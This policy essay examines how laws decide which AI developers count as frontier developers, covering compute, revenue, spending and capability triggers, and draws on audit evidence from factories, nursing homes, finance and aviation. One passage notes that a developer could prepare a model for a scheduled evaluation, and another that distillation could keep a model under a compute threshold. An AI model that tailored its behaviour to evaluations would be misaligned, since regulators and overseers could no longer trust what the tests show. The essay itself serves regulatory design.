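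California defines a "frontier developer" as a company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Most of the duties also depend on the law's revenue test. A developer cannot avoid the definition by arguing that its model is harmless, and officials cannot add a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. Only the legislature can change the definition. Legislators removed a provision that would have let the attorney general adjust it by regulation, one of several changes meant to address opposition, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reports that a state department will instead recommend updates every year.

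Leaving the number to elected legislators has stronger input legitimacy, in Scharpf's terms, while the European arrangement should produce faster corrections, though so far it hasn't. An internal Commission note listed a threshold review among the priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and national governments had asked for one. Two of those governments, France and Germany, wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, as *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) had reported the previous summer.

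### The case for a compute threshold

The best-known defence is Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). It treats compute as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, with capability tests as a supplement. Erben, Negele and colleagues, including Heim, defend the same approach and openly discuss its problems in a 2025 study for the Commission, also titled *Training Compute Thresholds*.

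Erben and colleagues' most practical argument is about timing. A developer must reserve chips and plan a large run in advance, so they think it would normally know one to three weeks before the final pre-training begins that a model will cross the compute threshold. Nobody can test a model's capabilities before it exists, so a compute rule can give a regulator warning months earlier than a capability test could.

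Training compute is also easier to verify than a claim that a model could help someone build a weapon. A cloud provider can see how many chips a customer used and for how long without seeing the model itself. But Erben and colleagues acknowledge that there is no standard method of counting compute across different kinds of model, and that regulators may lack the legal power to get cloud records. Outsiders without those records are much less accurate. When Epoch estimated compute from benchmark scores, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, which took 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, it estimated 1.5 × 10²⁵, wrongly placing the model above the European threshold.

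Proponents also point out that large training runs are expensive, so a compute threshold spares small developers. Anthropic has indicated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, from which Epoch estimates that it used about 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At that rate, reaching the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP costs roughly $10 million. Most start-ups and universities will never spend that much on one model. Mistral, a much smaller company than Google or Meta, probably has, since Epoch estimates that Mistral Large used 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

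### More models above the line

In its latest list, Epoch counts 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and mentions another 22 that might be. The newest models listed date from mid-2025, so the number is probably much higher now. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, including 81 above 10²⁶. Many of them will be well behind the best models of the day, and their developers will have a good argument that the rule was never meant for them.

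Erben and colleagues would use compute to identify only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and recommended raising the European threshold to 10²⁶. Epoch AI separately projected that around 30 models would exceed 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, so the higher threshold may soon cover more models than they intended.

They also suggest a moving threshold, for example one-tenth of the largest known training run. With Grok-3 as the largest, the threshold would be 4.6 × 10²⁵ and the 400-billion-parameter model above would be exempt. The threshold would rise as training runs grew, but a developer could no longer work out its duties from its own records. It would also need to know how much compute its rivals had used in training, which they may keep secret.

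Whether the compute threshold should rise depends on its purpose. A regulator that wants to examine the newest models with a limited staff should raise it as training runs grow. But better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so a regulator that wants to catch every model with a particular dangerous capability should lower it. A single threshold cannot serve both purposes for long.

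### Efficiency gains and GPT-5

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Sara Hooker's view that fixed compute thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing".

GPT-5 is good evidence for her argument. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 and still got better results on tasks such as coding. Until recently, most developers used about 100 times as much compute on pre-training, when the model learns from text, as on post-training, when they refine its behaviour. New techniques for training models to reason made extra post-training far more productive. Epoch roughly estimates that these techniques let a developer cut pre-training compute tenfold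 and get the same performance.

If that saving applied in full to the 400-billion-parameter example, pre-training would fall from 3.6 × 10²⁵ to 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Adding post-training at a hundredth of the original pre-training compute would bring the total to about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The new model would be as capable as the old one but would use less than half the compute set as the European threshold.

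Epoch estimates that GPT-4.5 was trained with 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If that is right, GPT-5 was below California's threshold when it became one of the best models in the world, while the older Grok-3 was far above it. Epoch considers the GPT-4.5 estimate imprecise, and if it is too low by a factor of two, GPT-4.5 was over the threshold. Even so, a developer could complain that the threshold treats similar models differently.

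The episode may not be repeated. Epoch thinks OpenAI was short of time and couldn't yet apply the new techniques to a larger model, and it predicted that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Erben and colleagues also concede that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened, but they still consider compute the best measure available before release. This doesn't contradict Hooker's point that compute is a poor measure, since they claim only that the alternatives are worse.

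### Computation at the point of use

A developer can also improve a model's answers after training by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that existing thresholds do not account for this. Ansari illustrates the problem with a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass, but only 10²⁴ in one that samples many answers. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this "threatens to break" the whole approach of using training-compute thresholds. It also notes that the gains level off, so a GPT-4-level model might not make good use of 100,000 times its normal computation.

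The threshold would not work well if it also counted the computation a model uses to answer questions. Answering requires only the first of the two training steps, so the 400-billion-parameter model uses about 8 × 10¹¹ operations per token. A million tokens of reasoning on a hard problem would take 8 × 10¹⁷ operations, roughly one part in 45 million of the training compute. That hardly changes the total, even if the model could not have solved the problem without it. Counting every answer the model ever gives would change the total, but the total would then mostly measure how popular the model was.

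### Distilled and modified models

In distillation, a developer uses a large model's output to train a small one. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model writes 5 trillion tokens of text, and the developer trains a 20-billion-parameter model on them. The small model's compute depends on what the law counts:

| What counts | Total FLOP | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|
| Training the small model | 6 × 10²³ | No |
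| The above, plus writing the text | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | No |
| The above, plus training the large model | 4.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

Erben and colleagues would start by counting all compute that directly contributes to the finished model, with specific exclusions. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, proposes excluding the compute used to generate synthetic training text. It argues that developers discard much of the text they generate and can't isolate the compute behind the part they keep. This is a real accounting problem, but the exclusion would also make distillation, which trains one model on another's output, a convenient way to stay below the threshold.

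Modifications also complicate the use of a compute threshold. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of a model's pre-training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, yet it can change what the model will do. Conversely, according to the industry submission, a small firm that made a minor change to a model just below 10²⁵ could push the total above the threshold in the EU's draft guidelines and become responsible for the model. Developers might then avoid small safety improvements to keep a model below the threshold.

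Any compute threshold will be somewhat arbitrary because, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes, most risks vary continuously while thresholds are discrete. A model trained with 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP is no safer than one trained with 10.1 × 10²⁴, just as a driver doesn't become dangerous by going one mile an hour over the speed limit. People accept speed limits anyway, partly because they can see roughly how speed affects danger. A compute threshold is harder to defend this way, because a slower car on the same road is usually safer, whereas a model trained with less compute may be more capable than one trained with more.

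### Revenue, research spending and capability

| Trigger | Is it predictable? | Is it even-handed? | Is it hard to evade? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, before training begins | Roughly, but efficient models escape | Only in part, because of distillation and computation at use |
| Revenue | Yes, from last year's accounts | It spares small firms, but also rich laboratories with few sales | Yes, if the law counts related companies |
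| Research spending | Mostly, though firms can dispute what counts as AI research | It covers rich laboratories, but also firms with many harmless projects | Fairly, since investors and auditors see the accounts |
| Tested capability | No, since results come after training | Yes, if the tests are good | Only if the developer can't tailor the model to the tests |

A revenue test is easy for the public to understand, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. Under SB 53, a laboratory that raised $5 billion from investors and had no customers would count as small, whatever models it trained. Choosing a revenue threshold is also as political as choosing a compute threshold. California's legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million in response to opposition.

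A test based on research spending would cover that laboratory and also capture work that a count of the final training run misses. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, when it released a flagship model with a smaller training run. A compute test would therefore have shown less frontier research at OpenAI in a year when a spending test would have shown more. Neither revenue nor spending identifies which of a company's models needs examining.

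The legal duties are meant to address what models can do, and even the industry submission prefers capability as the trigger in principle. But the submission also says that benchmarks are too unstable to provide legal certainty, because models soon reach the top scores and testers have to replace the benchmarks. A pure capability rule would also burden small firms, since every developer would have to run the tests to find out whether the law applied to it.

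Lawmakers can combine two triggers by requiring a developer to meet both or only one. Requiring both spares more firms but makes the rule easier to escape, because a developer need only avoid one. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have worked this way in its first years, covering a new model only if training it took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost over $100 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Requiring only one makes the rule harder to escape but covers more firms that pose little danger. Anthropic's framework uses both methods, requiring a large training run and either high AI revenue or high research spending. It would cover the laboratory with no customers if that laboratory spent over $1 billion a year on research, but it would still miss a cheap distilled model.

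The fairest combination uses compute to decide which developers must notify the regulator and test their models, and uses the test results to decide on any more burdensome measures. A wrongly included firm would then lose some time and money on tests instead of having its product suspended. The EU's presumption comes closer to this than California's fixed definition, because evidence can move a model into or out of the covered category. The industry submission proposes a capability test as an optional alternative to compute. If only the developer could choose that option, it would do so when the test exempted its model, and a dangerous model trained with too little compute to reach the threshold would stay outside the rules.

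## Field studies of regulated firms in other industries

Whichever trigger a law uses, its value depends on someone testing or auditing the developer and reporting the result honestly. The audit duties for frontier developers are too new to show whether auditors will do that. Researchers have studied the same problem in factories. They have also studied whether fair treatment leads people to comply in nursing homes and on farms.

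### Auditors who worked for the factory

The most thorough study comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the High Court set up an audit scheme in 1996 for factories likely to pollute heavily. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how the researchers worked with the state's pollution board to change how the scheme operated. Under the original rules, a private auditor visited each factory three times a year, measured the pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gas, and sent a report to the board.

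The scheme had safeguards that would seem credible in an AI bill. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, and no audit firm could serve the same factory for more than three years in a row. The board could decertify an auditor that filed false reports, and a factory that filed no report risked closure.

But each factory chose its auditor and paid the fee, which averaged about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480). Duflo and colleagues estimated that travel, sampling and laboratory work cost about 26,000 rupees, so an auditor who took all the measurements would have lost money on an average job. An auditor who invented them kept most of the fee and might be hired again the next year. Factories could shop around for a lenient auditor, so a reputation for leniency helped auditors win work.

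Regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable, and the board gave the reports only a cursory look. Industry sued to abolish the scheme, arguing that the board never followed up on the reports, but lost. The factories' complaint had some merit, because the audits cost money and their results were of little use to anyone.

### Four changes to the audit market

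The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile plants. Duflo and colleagues randomly picked about half of them and changed four things over two years:

1. **Choice.** The researchers assigned an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
2. **Payment.** The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, so the factory could not reward a good report or withhold the fee for a bad one.
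3. **Rechecks.** Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that this could happen to any of their readings.
4. **Accuracy pay.** In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings best matched the rechecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

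These changes depend on one another. Higher pay makes honest work affordable, but an auditor who skips the work saves the same 26,000 rupees whether the fee is 24,000 or 45,000. Rechecks make skipping it risky, but if factories still did the hiring, lenient auditors would get more business. The accuracy pay alone was too small to outweigh the savings from skipping the work, because the top and bottom rates differed by only 17,500 rupees. Auditors presumably also feared that the board would drop them.

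To find out how much auditors lied under the old system, the researchers also had the colleges recheck a sample of the other factories without warning the auditors. The table, calculated from the study's estimates, compares the auditors' reports with the rechecks.

| Share of pollution readings | Old system: auditors | Old system: rechecks | New system: auditors | New system: rechecks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
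| Within the legal limit | 84.5% | 55.7% | 66.9% | 61.5% |
| Just within it (75–100% of the limit) | 36.7% | 9.7% | 17.9% | 9.4% |

Under the old system, auditors overstated compliance by 28.8 percentage points. The reform cut this to 5.4 points. The overstatement was worst for particles in chimney gas. Auditors under the old system reported that 93 percent of factories met the limit, but rechecks found that only 41 percent did.

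Even among audit firms that worked under both systems in the same year, readings were about 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance where the new rules applied. This is the best evidence that the hiring arrangement was at fault, since a firm's skills and scruples did not change between factories.

The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because every factory in the reformed group received all of them. Reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the pay helped. But that comparison was not randomized, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the rise.

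### Did honest reports reduce pollution?

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the reformed group. This result is less secure than the one on false reports because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues defend keeping those readings on the grounds that the same factories had polluted heavily before.

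Almost all of the improvement came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The board's enforcement habits probably explain this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off power in under 10 percent of cases where a factory exceeded the limit by less than half, compared with over 70 percent where a factory exceeded it more than tenfold. Only the factories that expected the board to act on an honest report reduced their pollution.

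The reform also made no clear difference to the share of factories that filed no audit, which was about three in ten in each year of the experiment. Some of these factories claimed to be exempt, much as employers could under New York City's hiring law.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate benefits of $7,300 per factory and costs of $1,300, though they counted only part of what factories spent on cutting pollution. They also warn that two years is a short time, and that auditors and recheckers might eventually learn to collude.

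### What this means for AI auditors

The FRONTIER Act's bans on financial stakes and result-dependent fees are sensible, but neither would have fixed the problem in Gujarat, because an auditor on a fixed fee still wants next year's contract. The pooled funding and random assignment in Anthropic's June framework are closer to the Gujarat reform than the company's later draft bill is.

The temptation could be stronger in AI. A Gujarat audit team could take up to 15 factories a year, so a fully booked team that lost one client lost about 7 percent of its work. An evaluator with three frontier developers as clients would lose a third of its work if one left, but it would also have a more valuable reputation to protect. Duflo and colleagues accept that concentrated audit markets can encourage better work for this reason, but they think recent American history shows that reputation isn't enough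 without oversight.

Random assignment would be harder in AI than in textiles, because an evaluator may need months to understand a developer's systems, whereas an auditor who has learned to sample wastewater can do it at any plant. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning about a client is expensive. Developers might also object that a randomly chosen evaluator could be incompetent or leak their secrets. The regulator could address much of that objection by choosing only from licensed evaluators, which the FRONTIER Act would create anyway for its top tier.

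### Fair treatment in Australian nursing homes

Better auditors make cheating harder, but a regulator might also make firms less inclined to cheat by treating them fairly. Makkai and Braithwaite tested this theory on Australian nursing homes in *Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance* (1996), which they described as the first quantitative test of it on organizations rather than individuals.

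The Australian government took over nursing home inspections from the states in 1987 and set 31 standards on matters such as health care, privacy and safety. A team of at least two inspectors spent an average of six and a half hours in each home, rated it on every standard and then discussed the ratings with the staff. The researchers obtained ratings for 410 homes and a second set for 341 of them, mostly 18 to 20 months later. They surveyed directors who had been in charge at both inspections, and their main analysis covers 192 homes.

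Directors judged whether inspectors were consistent and unbiased, respected their rights, listened to them and corrected mistakes. Makkai and Braithwaite combined the answers into one fairness score from 0 to 10 and checked whether homes with higher scores improved more between inspections, allowing for differences such as location.

Perceived fairness was associated with directors' satisfaction with the regime. The correlation was 0.54, far higher than the correlation between satisfaction and the ratings themselves (0.15 at most). Fairness was not clearly associated with better compliance. Each extra point of perceived fairness was associated with meeting 0.15 more standards out of 31, with a margin of error of about 0.4, so there may be a small benefit or none. Directors' approval alone would have made fair treatment look much more effective than the compliance results show.

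The punishment each director expected, calculated from the director's own estimates as deterrence theory recommends, also did not predict improvement. Encouragement from inspectors, such as giving credit for improvements, did predict it. A typical difference (one standard deviation) in how often inspectors reported using encouragement was associated with meeting about 1.5 more standards.

One part of fairness, the director's feeling of having had some control over the process, did predict improvement. Makkai and Braithwaite had expected this after watching 58 inspections, so it is less likely to be a chance result among several tests. But directors gave their views after the second inspection, so those who had just received better ratings may have been more willing to say that the inspectors had listened. Talkative directors may also have negotiated higher ratings without improving anything.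 The researchers doubt this because independent inspectors who rated the same homes agreed very closely.

### Danish farmers and people who doubt the law

Studies of Danish farmers give more support to the idea that duty matters. *Motivation for Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (Winter and May, 2001) found that a sense of duty and the opinions of others influenced farmers' compliance as much as calculations of cost and punishment did. Whether farmers knew the rules was also critical. *Information, interesser og miljøregulering* (Winter and May, 2002) reported that information helped to bring about compliance but had less influence than expected.

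In the farm studies, Winter and May also found that formality in inspectors helped up to a point, which differed from what much of the earlier literature had led researchers to expect. An earlier study, *Regulatory enforcement and compliance* (May and Winter, 1999), found that municipal agencies' decisions about enforcement mattered more than the styles of individual inspectors.

These are correlations, and farmers who comply for other reasons may come to think of themselves as dutiful. Knowledge of the rules should matter less for frontier developers, which employ lawyers to read them. It could still matter where a rule is unclear, as in the dispute over whether OpenAI followed its own safety framework.

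Murphy, Tyler and Curtis (2009), in *Nurturing regulatory compliance*, separated the legitimacy of an authority from the legitimacy of the law it enforces, which most earlier research had not done. In surveys about taxation, social security and law enforcement, they found that fair procedures mattered more for compliance among people who questioned the law than among those who accepted it. Murphy (2016), in *Turning defiance into compliance with procedural justice*, later surveyed tax offenders repeatedly and found that fair treatment could also improve compliance among resistant people. That study relied on offenders' own accounts of their compliance, which they have reasons to exaggerate.

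This may explain the weak result in the nursing homes. Directors agreed with the inspectors on an average of 28.5 of the 31 ratings, and 84 percent said inspectors had shown no bias against them. Few directors therefore had a grievance for fair treatment to overcome. Makkai and Braithwaite warn that other aspects of fairness might matter more where firms are less content.

Applied to AI, this predicts that a fair hearing would do more to secure cooperation from xAI, which denies that a legislature may make it describe its training data, than from OpenAI, which has asked for mandatory rules. But the finding comes from individual taxpayers and may not hold for a company with a legal department. Evidence on companies is still thin. *Examining Procedural Justice and Legitimacy in Corporate Offending and Beyond-Compliance Behavior* (2018) noted that nobody had yet tested the theory on corporate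 wrongdoing, and its own test surveyed professionals rather than observing firms.

### When firms keep their own promises

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2010) studied which American industrial facilities kept their promises to police themselves. Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to do so. Facilities kept their promises more often when regulators were closely watching them and their competitors, and when no explicit threat of punishment had prompted the promise. The researchers concluded that self-regulation can draw on a firm's sense of duty but can't replace ordinary enforcement.

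*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008), an earlier paper by the same researchers, examined a self-policing programme run by the Environmental Protection Agency. Government Executive's *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008) quotes its main findings. On average, facilities that joined later had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and regulators inspected them less closely. There was strong evidence of both effects among facilities with clean records, but none among those with worse records.

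Facilities chose whether to join, so the well-run ones might have improved anyway. This matters less to a regulator than to a scientist, because if a promise from a firm with a clean record reliably predicts better conduct, the regulator can send its inspectors elsewhere whether or not joining caused the improvement. A promise from a firm with a bad record is not a reason to inspect it less.

Frontier developers have barely begun to build a compliance record, so regulators can't yet sort them this way. Short and Toffel's results also suggest that the White House accord should work better if state regulators are monitoring its signatories. A federal law that removed the state duties before its own took effect could therefore weaken the voluntary promises as well. The signatories' motives are harder to classify, because no agency had threatened to punish them for refusing to sign, but Congress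 already had a bill before it.

### A handful of very large developers

Duflo and colleagues could detect effects because they studied hundreds of factories. Suppose a regulator randomly split six frontier developers into two groups of three and assigned auditors to one group. There are 20 ways to pick three companies from six, so even if all three with assigned auditors reported more honestly than the other three, this result would occur by chance one time in 20 if the auditors made no difference. Any less complete separation between the groups would be even weaker evidence.

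A regulator could randomize something more numerous, such as which of 60 model evaluations a second team repeats. This would measure how often auditors skew their findings, though not whether independent auditors make a developer safer. Repeating some evaluations could also make auditors more honest on the others, which would be good in itself but would make the two groups harder to compare. In Gujarat, auditors who had recently had one reading rechecked became more accurate at factories still under the old system, apparently because they realized that their readings could be rechecked there too.

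Rechecking also requires a right answer to compare against. Gujarat had a numerical limit for each pollutant, and the auditors and recheckers used the same equipment and procedures. But two competent, honest evaluators might disagree about whether a model gives real help to someone building a biological weapon. Paying evaluators for accuracy could then do harm, because a formula based on agreement would cut an evaluator's pay for finding a danger that the second team missed, and evaluators would learn to stick to conventional tests.

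Inspectors can sometimes apply vague-sounding standards consistently. Nursing home standards on privacy and dignity sound much vaguer than a limit on soot, but independent inspectors' total ratings of the same home had a correlation of 0.93 to 0.96. AI regulators could test their own standards the same way, by having two teams evaluate the same models separately before attaching penalties to the results. High agreement would show that a developer's result doesn't depend on which team it gets, but it would not prove that the tests catch the real dangers.

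Another difficulty is that Gujarat's auditors arranged their visits in advance, which let factories run their cleaning equipment on the day. The rechecks were unannounced. A developer could likewise prepare a model for a scheduled evaluation. To catch this, an evaluator would need access to the version customers use, at a time the developer didn't choose.

AI regulators also lack the pollution board's record of tough enforcement. In the year before the experiment, the board had cut off power or water to about 10 percent of the factories studied. SB 53's fines are too small to worry the largest developers. If an honest auditor found a serious weakness at one of these companies, the company might do nothing, like the factories that were just over the pollution limit.

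A new regulator doesn't have to begin with bad relations, however. Australia's inspection programme was new, and most of the directors came to approve of how it treated them. Inspectors discussed their ratings with staff before finalizing them and sometimes went back for more information. An AI auditor could easily do the same with a draft report, and being heard was the only part of fairness that correlated with better compliance.

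Resentment could also do damage that compliance records would not show. Makkai and Braithwaite quote the head of an American nursing-home association, who claimed that an owner angry about a fine would pay it by spending less on residents' food. An AI developer that resented its audits could similarly pay for them by cutting its safety research, and the auditor would still report that it had met every requirement.

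The same researchers asked why nursing homes rarely appealed against a ban on new admissions, a severe penalty for a business that depends on filling beds. A New Jersey inspector explained that the ban ended as soon as the home fixed the problem, so the home could end it itself. The FRONTIER Act normally gives developers a similar chance to fix a problem before a suspension. But a developer told that its model might escape human control may not know what fix would satisfy the regulator, whereas a nursing home knows how to repair a fire door.

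## Case histories from finance, aviation, nuclear power, medicines and smoke-free laws

The studies of factories, nursing homes and farms each cover a few years at most. Acceptance of a rule can take decades to grow or fade, so the best evidence comes from industries that governments began regulating long ago.

### Auditors after Enron

Before 2002, American auditors largely regulated themselves. States licensed them, and from 1978 a part-time board oversaw them, but it had little authority and the audit firms dominated it. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act ended this arrangement. *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014) reviewed more than 120 studies of the act.

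Enron, an energy company that had hidden its debts, went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned more from Enron for consulting than for auditing, and its staff had shredded Enron documents as investigators closed in. Congress was still debating reform when WorldCom, a telephone company, admitted in June 2002 that it had misreported $3.8 billion of expenses. A month later the Senate passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act by 99 votes to 0 and the House by 423 to 3.

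The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation that sets auditing standards and inspects and disciplines audit firms. Only two of its five board members may be auditors. The Act also gave the power to hire the auditor to a committee of independent directors rather than to managers, and banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. Section 404, the Act's most disputed part, required managers to assess their company's internal controls against error and fraud (404(a)) and the outside auditor to give an opinion on those controls (404(b)). Companies still pay their auditors, as the Gujarat factories did, but the PCAOB now inspects the auditors.

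*Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2015) tested whether inspecting auditors made investors trust company accounts more. The researchers measured how far a company's share price moves when its profit differs from analysts' forecasts. If investors trust the figures more, a surprise of the same size should move the price further. The PCAOB began inspecting different auditors at different times, so the researchers could compare companies whose auditors had already been inspected with companies whose auditors had not.

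After the PCAOB began inspecting auditors, share prices responded almost 20 percent more strongly to profit surprises, so a surprise that used to move a price by 2 percent would now move it by nearly 2.4 percent. That estimate compares American companies with foreign ones whose auditors the PCAOB did not yet inspect. The response also rose among clients of small auditors. These auditors had their first inspections over three years when few other parts of the Act were taking effect, which makes it less likely that another reform caused the change.

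Investors can be wrong, so share prices alone don't show that inspections improved audits. Some foreign governments refused to let the PCAOB inspect auditors in their countries. Lamoreaux (2016) compared these auditors with foreign auditors that the PCAOB could inspect. Those open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' controls. Their clients also manipulated earnings less. Countries that refuse inspections may differ in other ways, but the result agrees with the one from share prices.

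Audits still miss many problems. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, cites a study of companies that later had to correct their accounts. Auditors had given only 34 percent of them an unfavourable opinion on their controls during the period of the errors or the year before, and had given the rest a favourable one. Coates and Srinivasan concluded that financial reporting probably improved after the Act, but that nobody had shown how much of the improvement it caused or whether its benefits exceeded its costs.

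### Companies' complaints and what became of them

Large American companies spent an average of $5.9 million each complying with Section 404 in its first year. Costs fell 15 to 40 percent in the second year, and by about another quarter after the PCAOB relaxed its standard in 2007, according to the surveys that Coates and Srinivasan collected.

Smaller companies had more reason to complain. Fox News' *Sarbanes-Oxley Takes Toll on Smaller Firms* reported GAO figures from 2006, when companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees per $100 of revenue, compared with 13 cents for companies worth over $1 billion. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, repeatedly postponed the requirement for an auditor's opinion for the smallest companies until Congress exempted them permanently in 2010. Two years later, Congress exempted most newly listed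 companies for up to five years.

In 2011, SEC staff found no specific evidence that the savings from a wider exemption would justify the loss of investor protection, as Insurance Journal's *SEC* (2011) reported. More recent GAO figures suggest that losing the exemption has a moderate cost. Audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 percent, when companies lost it, though the sample of 98 companies may not be typical.

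It is less clear whether the exemptions did any harm. According to SEC figures cited by GAO, 2.5 percent of small exempt companies corrected a material error in their accounts in an average year between 2014 and 2016, compared with 2.7 percent of somewhat larger companies without an exemption. The rate for newly listed exempt companies was 4 percent, but young companies might make more mistakes under any rule. The figures also count only detected errors, and companies may detect fewer without the extra audit work.

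Companies became somewhat more favourable to Section 404 over time. The SEC surveyed about 2,900 of them in the winter of 2008–09. 39 percent thought the rule's benefits at least equalled its costs for financial years that had already ended, and 46 percent thought so for the year in progress. Companies that had complied for longer also tended to see more benefit. But compliance had recently become cheaper, which could explain the change without any growth in the rule's legitimacy. The survey also could not include some small companies that had left the stock market after 2002, so it may have missed those that found the rule hardest to bear.

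Companies were also more likely to see the rule's benefits in other companies' accounts than in their own. In a 2013 GAO survey, 52 percent said the auditor's opinion gave them more confidence in other companies' accounts, but only 30 percent thought it raised investors' confidence in their own. AI developers might likewise see more benefit in audits of their competitors, since an accident at one laboratory could bring strict rules on all of them. A developer could then sincerely support audits across the industry while resenting having to undergo them itself.

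Political opposition to the Act lasted longer than much of the companies' resentment. At a House hearing in 2025, three of the four witnesses mainly criticized the cost of section 404(b), according to Thomson Reuters' *House Panel Revisits Sarbanes-Oxley as Smaller Companies Cite Rising Burdens*. One of them, Cunningham (2025), called the Act a "prompt and effective response" to the scandals but said it had since become a rigid, costly process. He accepted the law's purpose and disputed one section, a position that a survey would miss if it asked only whether people support or oppose the Act.

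### An inspector under pressure

In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget and staff. In August 2026 the board published the results of its latest inspections of the four largest audit firms. Inspectors had found serious deficiencies in 26 percent of the audits they examined in 2022 and 2023, 20 percent in 2024 and 8 percent in 2025. At Ernst & Young the rate fell from 37 percent to 5 percent in two years.

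CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be* (2026) estimates a 1 in 14,000 chance that the last year's overall improvement was luck. Either the audits got much better or the inspections got softer. The article leans towards softer inspections, partly because the PCAOB published no study of how the firms had improved, though it had done so the year before. But the article calls this speculation, because the law keeps the inspection process confidential. An AI regulator that reported fewer violations each year would raise the same doubt among the public, unless a separate body repeated some of its inspections.

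Finance is also an unusually favourable case for disclosure. Section 404 forces a company to reveal bad controls but does not require it to have good ones. It relies on investors to react, which they do because they stand to lose money. SB 53 relies on publication in much the same way, but the victims of an attack that used an AI model might not be the developer's investors or customers, so they would have no shares to sell in response.

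### Boeing checks its own aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify every new aircraft design, but it has long delegated much of the work to manufacturers' own employees. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *House Report 116-579* explains that companies in the delegation programme may perform certain functions for the agency, including approving design changes. The arrangement is sensible because Boeing's engineers know its aircraft better than any official could and the FAA has a limited staff. Congress wanted more delegation, and a law of 5 October 2018 told the FAA to "delegate fully" the functions it had authorized a company to perform, with some exceptions, according to notes to the U.S. Code reproduced by CustomsMobile.

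Twenty-four days later a Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157. In both cases a faulty sensor on the outside of the aircraft triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one. The FAA had certified the MAX in 2017, so the 2018 law did not cause the crashes, but they discredited the thinking behind it.

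The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and secrecy, and "grossly insufficient oversight" by an FAA that the company had captured. Democratic staff wrote the report, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The Transportation Department's inspector general was milder but also found that weaknesses in certification and delegation had hindered oversight and left officials with a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS, as AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021) reported.

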